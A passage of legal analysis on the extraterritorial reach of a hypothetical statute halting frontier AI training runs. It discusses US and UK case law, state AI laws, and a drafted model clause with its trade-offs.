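Two rulings of June 2026 continue this line. In *Cisco Systems v Doe*, Falun Gong members had accused Cisco of complicity in torture in China. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports that the Court denied judges any power to authorise new categories of claims under the Alien Tort Statute. In *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026), the Court had to decide whether a migrant stopped on the Mexican side of the border "arrives in the United States" and may therefore apply for asylum. The majority ruled against the migrants on the ordinary meaning of the words, and held that the presumption would have led to the same result. The presumption can thus decide between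 two readings of a phrase as well as limit a statute whose meaning is clear.

### Applying the test to a silent halt statute

Suppose the regulating state's courts follow the American test and its halt statute says only "No person shall train a model above the limit". The statute gives no clear sign that it applies abroad, because "no person" is a general term like "any", which does not rebut the presumption. A preamble about worldwide catastrophe would probably not help much, since the Court in *Morrison* gave no weight to a mention of foreign countries in the statute's statement of purpose. The Court did accept that context can supply the sign, so a committee report about foreign laboratories might help a little.

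The outcome then depends on the focus that a judge finds in the sentence.

| Focus | What must happen at home | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | The operation of the computers | The statute covers nobody |
| The decision to train | Ordering or directing the run | It may cover some of the 20 staff and the parent's directors |
| The danger, under the *Abitron* majority's rule | The training | It covers nobody |
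| The danger, under Justice Sotomayor's rule | The threatened harm | It may cover all 200 staff and the developer |

The computation is the most natural focus, because the limit is a number of operations and the offence is complete when the machines pass it. All the machines are in the host state, so the work of the 20 employees at home would make no difference under the American test.

The regulating state would argue that the statute applies to persons, and that an engineer who submits a training job trains the model from wherever she is sitting. This reading would cover those of the 20 who steer the run, but it would work less well against the parent. In *Nestlé USA v Doe* (2021), people who had been trafficked as children to cocoa farms in Ivory Coast sued American companies that bought from the farms and financed them. The Supreme Court held that decisions made at an American headquarters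 were too general to make the claim domestic. A parent that had approved a budget would cite that ruling, but one that had chosen the size of the run would have more difficulty relying on it. *Al Otro Lado* might also count against the state, if a judge thought that the state's reading gave the statute effect across the border.

If the focus is the danger, Justice Sotomayor and the three justices who joined her opinion would probably find the case domestic. The majority's reasoning supports the opposite result. It treated confusion as a required feature of an unlawful use, not a separate event, and a judge could treat the danger in a training run the same way. It also objected that the minority's test would require less connection to the United States than some openly extraterritorial statutes, which require actual effects there. A halt statute based on a 1 in 500 chance of disaster would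 require even less. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality*, whose author had filed a brief supporting the minority's position, calls the majority's version of the presumption a conduct-only test.

Because the halt statute creates a crime, a prosecutor could also rely on *United States v Bowman* (1922). American seamen had plotted to make a government-owned shipping company pay for 1,000 tons of fuel oil in Rio de Janeiro when the ship would receive only 600. The Supreme Court applied a fraud statute that did not mention conduct abroad, reasoning that a government's right to defend itself against fraud does not depend on where the fraud happens. But it distinguished crimes against private people, such as murder, for which Congress must make clear that it intends the statute to apply abroad. A halt statute mainly protects the population,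 so it belongs with those crimes unless the legislature presents it as a defence of the state itself.

Some legal systems have general rules on where every offence applies. Under those in the German Criminal Code, a halt statute that did not specify its territorial reach would probably cover the 20 staff at home but not the 60 citizens abroad, whose work is lawful where they do it.

### The *Charming Betsy* rule

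American judges also follow an older rule, that an act of Congress should never be read "to violate the law of nations" if another reading is possible. Chief Justice Marshall stated it in *Murray v Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804). An American warship had seized the schooner in 1800 on a voyage to Guadeloupe, under a law that barred Americans from trading with French territory. Its owner, Jared Shattuck, was born in Connecticut but had moved to the Danish island of St Thomas and become a Danish subject. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover him.

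This rule restrains a halt statute less than the presumption does, since international law gives the regulating state a basis for regulating many of the people involved. It would mainly protect the developer's 120 foreign staff. If a statute applied "anywhere in the world" to "any person", the presumption would no longer protect them, but a judge could still read "person" to mean someone with a genuine connection to the state. Clear wording defeats this rule as well. If the legislature expressly named foreign engineers, an American court would apply the statute to them and leave diplomats to deal with the breach of international law.

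### Documents held abroad

British judges have applied a similar presumption to investigative powers. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office was investigating suspected bribery involving the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. When an executive of the American parent came to London for a meeting, an official handed her a notice requiring the parent to produce documents it held in the United States. The Office relied on the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets it require "any other person" to produce documents. The Divisional Court upheld the notice because the parent had a "sufficient connection" with the United Kingdom.

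In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The parent had never carried on business in the United Kingdom, and nothing in the Act showed that Parliament meant to give the Office this power over such a company. Parliament had instead set up procedures for asking foreign governments for evidence, with safeguards that a notice would bypass. Adding a "sufficient connection" test would have meant rewriting the Act.

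A demand for the training logs could also fail if an inspector handed it to the developer's chief executive while she was visiting the regulating state. This could happen even if the halt statute's ban clearly applied abroad, because a judge would examine the inspector's power separately from the ban's reach. The state would then have to ask the host state for the logs, and the host state has no reason to help.

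### American state laws on frontier AI

American state laws on frontier AI have not tested how the presumption applies to halt statutes, because they mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention where the training happens, so a company can meet it by training abroad. But the law only requires the company to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and sets no limit on training.

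New York's RAISE Act has an express scope clause. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If the regulating state were New York, the 20 employees might be enough to show that the developer built its model partly there. Once they left, the clause would not cover the run until someone used the model in New York. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither law forbids a training run anywhere.

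State courts, not federal ones, decide how far state statutes apply, and the Transnational Litigation Blog notes that some states have rejected any presumption. California's securities fraud statute covers fraud committed in California wherever the shares change hands, almost the reverse of *Morrison*. Illinois, whose frontier law is SB 315, is stricter. In *Avery v State Farm* (2005), its Supreme Court refused to apply a consumer fraud statute to customers in other states unless the events had occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois". If an Illinois court applied that rule to a frontier statute that did not specify its geographic reach, the statute would not cover a training run with 180 of its 200 staff and all its machines abroad.

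An American state that clearly banned foreign training would face a constitutional obstacle that a national government does not. In *Crosby v National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state ban on training in a friendly country could fail for the same reason if it undermined federal policy.

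### A model clause

Congress has already written a provision with much of what a halt statute needs. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia could not sue under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, because it did not mention work abroad. Congress amended the law the same year, and it now covers citizens working in a foreign country, except those employed by foreign companies that no American company controls. It also excuses discrimination that the host country's law requires. The following clause, written for the running example, adapts that design.

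> (1) A person to whom this section applies must not knowingly take part in training a model above the limit, wherever the computers are.
>
> (2) This section applies to:
>
> (a) a person who, while in this State, directs, operates or pays for the training, or supplies code or model weights for it, including code or weights that others copy abroad;
>
> (b) a citizen of this State, wherever the citizen acts;
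>
> (c) a company formed under the law of this State, for its own acts anywhere and for training by a foreign company in which it holds more than half the votes, in which case only the parent is liable;
>
> (d) any other person, if the government has published a finding, based on tests of the model or an earlier version, that the training threatens mass death in this State, and the person continues after receiving the finding.
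>
> (3) A person charged under paragraph (b), (c) or (d) has a defence if the law of the country where the person acted required the conduct under threat of a severe penalty, and the person neither sought that requirement nor ignored an available exemption.
>
> (4) The regulator may require anyone to whom this section applies to produce records of the training, wherever the records are.
>
> (5) If a court holds any paragraph of subsection (2) invalid, the others remain in force. If it holds subsection (3) invalid, paragraphs (b), (c) and (d) cease to have effect.

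### Choices and costs

A halt statute that applies "wherever the computers are" gives American judges the clear sign they look for before applying a statute abroad. The phrase "to the full extent that international law allows" is similar to the wording that failed in *Abitron*, and it would require judges to settle every dispute about the bases of jurisdiction before they could tell an engineer whether she had committed a crime. The wording must also be in the right section of the statute. When Congress answered *Morrison* in 2010 by letting the government, but not private investors, sue over some foreign frauds, it amended the section on the courts' jurisdiction, even though the Supreme Court had just held that a statute's reach is a separate matter from jurisdiction. Defendants argued for years that the amendment had therefore changed nothing, until an appeals court rejected the argument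 in 2019.

**Conduct at home.** Paragraph (a) relies on territorial jurisdiction and is the hardest to challenge. It mentions copies because of *Microsoft v AT&T* (2007). Microsoft had sent master versions of Windows abroad, where computer makers copied them and installed the copies. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not "supplied" the installed copies from the United States, relying partly on the presumption. If paragraph (a) did not mention copies, a programmer could send one file to the host state and argue that the code on the training machines was a copy made abroad. The paragraph does give a developer a reason to move its staff abroad, and the regulating state would then lose their skills and taxes.

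**Citizens.** Paragraph (b) relies on nationality and covers the 60 citizens who work abroad. It leaves out former citizens and foreigners who live in the regulating state. In *Morrison* the Court held that when a statute provides for some application abroad, the presumption limits that provision to its terms, so a judge would not extend paragraph (b) to either group. The omission is deliberate, because former citizens have a weaker link to the state and residents who act at home already fall under paragraph (a). However, a resident who joined the run during a long trip abroad would not be covered.

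**Subsidiaries.** Paragraph (c) regulates the parent instead of the foreign company, which avoids the most disputed claim to jurisdiction based on ownership. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but a parent can avoid it by selling shares. Here the parent holds 60 per cent, so selling 10 percentage points would leave it with exactly half and end its liability. A test of actual influence would prevent this, but the parent's lawyers could then dispute whether each board appointment or loan agreement gave it influence.

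**Threats to security.** Paragraph (d) is the only part that covers the 120 foreign staff, and it relies on the protective principle where that principle is weakest. The published finding and the notice ensure that whoever continues the training knows of a specific danger, but they also delay the paragraph's use. If testing and publication take 60 days, a 100-day run that began on the first day has only 40 days left when the notice arrives. A legislature that dropped these conditions could act sooner, but it would be claiming authority over every large training run in the world.

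The foreign compulsion defence protects citizens who face conflicting orders from two states, but the host state can create the defence by ordering staff to continue. The conditions in subsection (3) would probably exclude the developer's executives but not ordinary engineers. People in the home state cannot use the defence, because the host state has no power to punish them there.

Subsection (4), on records, addresses the problem raised by *KBR* in one line. The regulating state will not get the logs this way if the host state forbids people to hand them over, but it can penalise a parent company that has copies and refuses to provide them.

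**Severability.** American courts usually try to save the rest of a statute when they strike down part of it, so subsection (5) may only confirm what they would do anyway. Its second sentence matters more, because removing an exception makes a ban wider. In *Barr v American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a ban on automated calls to mobile phones that exempted callers collecting government debts. The Supreme Court found the exemption unconstitutional and removed it, so the ban covered the debt collectors and still covered the political groups. If a court did the same to the compulsion defence, citizens under foreign orders would lose a protection the legislature meant them to have. A severability clause can also encourage legislators to pass a doubtful paragraph and expect judges to remove it.

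### Naming too much

Explicit wording that satisfies a domestic court that a statute applies abroad also helps foreign governments retaliate. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans sue anyone who traffics in property that Cuba confiscated from them. Its wording is explicit enough that plaintiffs keep bringing cases, and WilmerHale's *David Bowker and Alyson Zureick Examine How Three Supreme Court Rulings Are* (2026) reports that two rulings from the Court's latest term may make those claims easier. The Act was also one of the laws that led the EU to adopt its blocking statute. A halt statute that doesn't mention conduct abroad would probably not provoke foreign governments, but it would also fail to reach a training run abroad.

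Paragraphs (a) to (c) seem worth the risk, since they regulate people and companies with strong links to the regulating state. The host state may still block them, but it will struggle to persuade third countries that the claims are outrageous. But a rival could copy paragraph (d) word for word and use it against the regulating state's own defence laboratory. It could do so even if no minister ever made a finding under the paragraph, because enacting it shows that the state accepts the principle.

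A cautious legislature could therefore enact the clause without paragraph (d) and keep a separate bill ready for a model that fails its tests. Passing that bill in an emergency would take time, perhaps more than a 100-day run allows. Another option is to exempt training in countries that apply an equivalent limit, which gives other governments a reason to adopt the limit instead of a blocking statute. The exemption would not help against the host state in the running example, which allows the run, but it could reduce the number of countries willing to side with that state.
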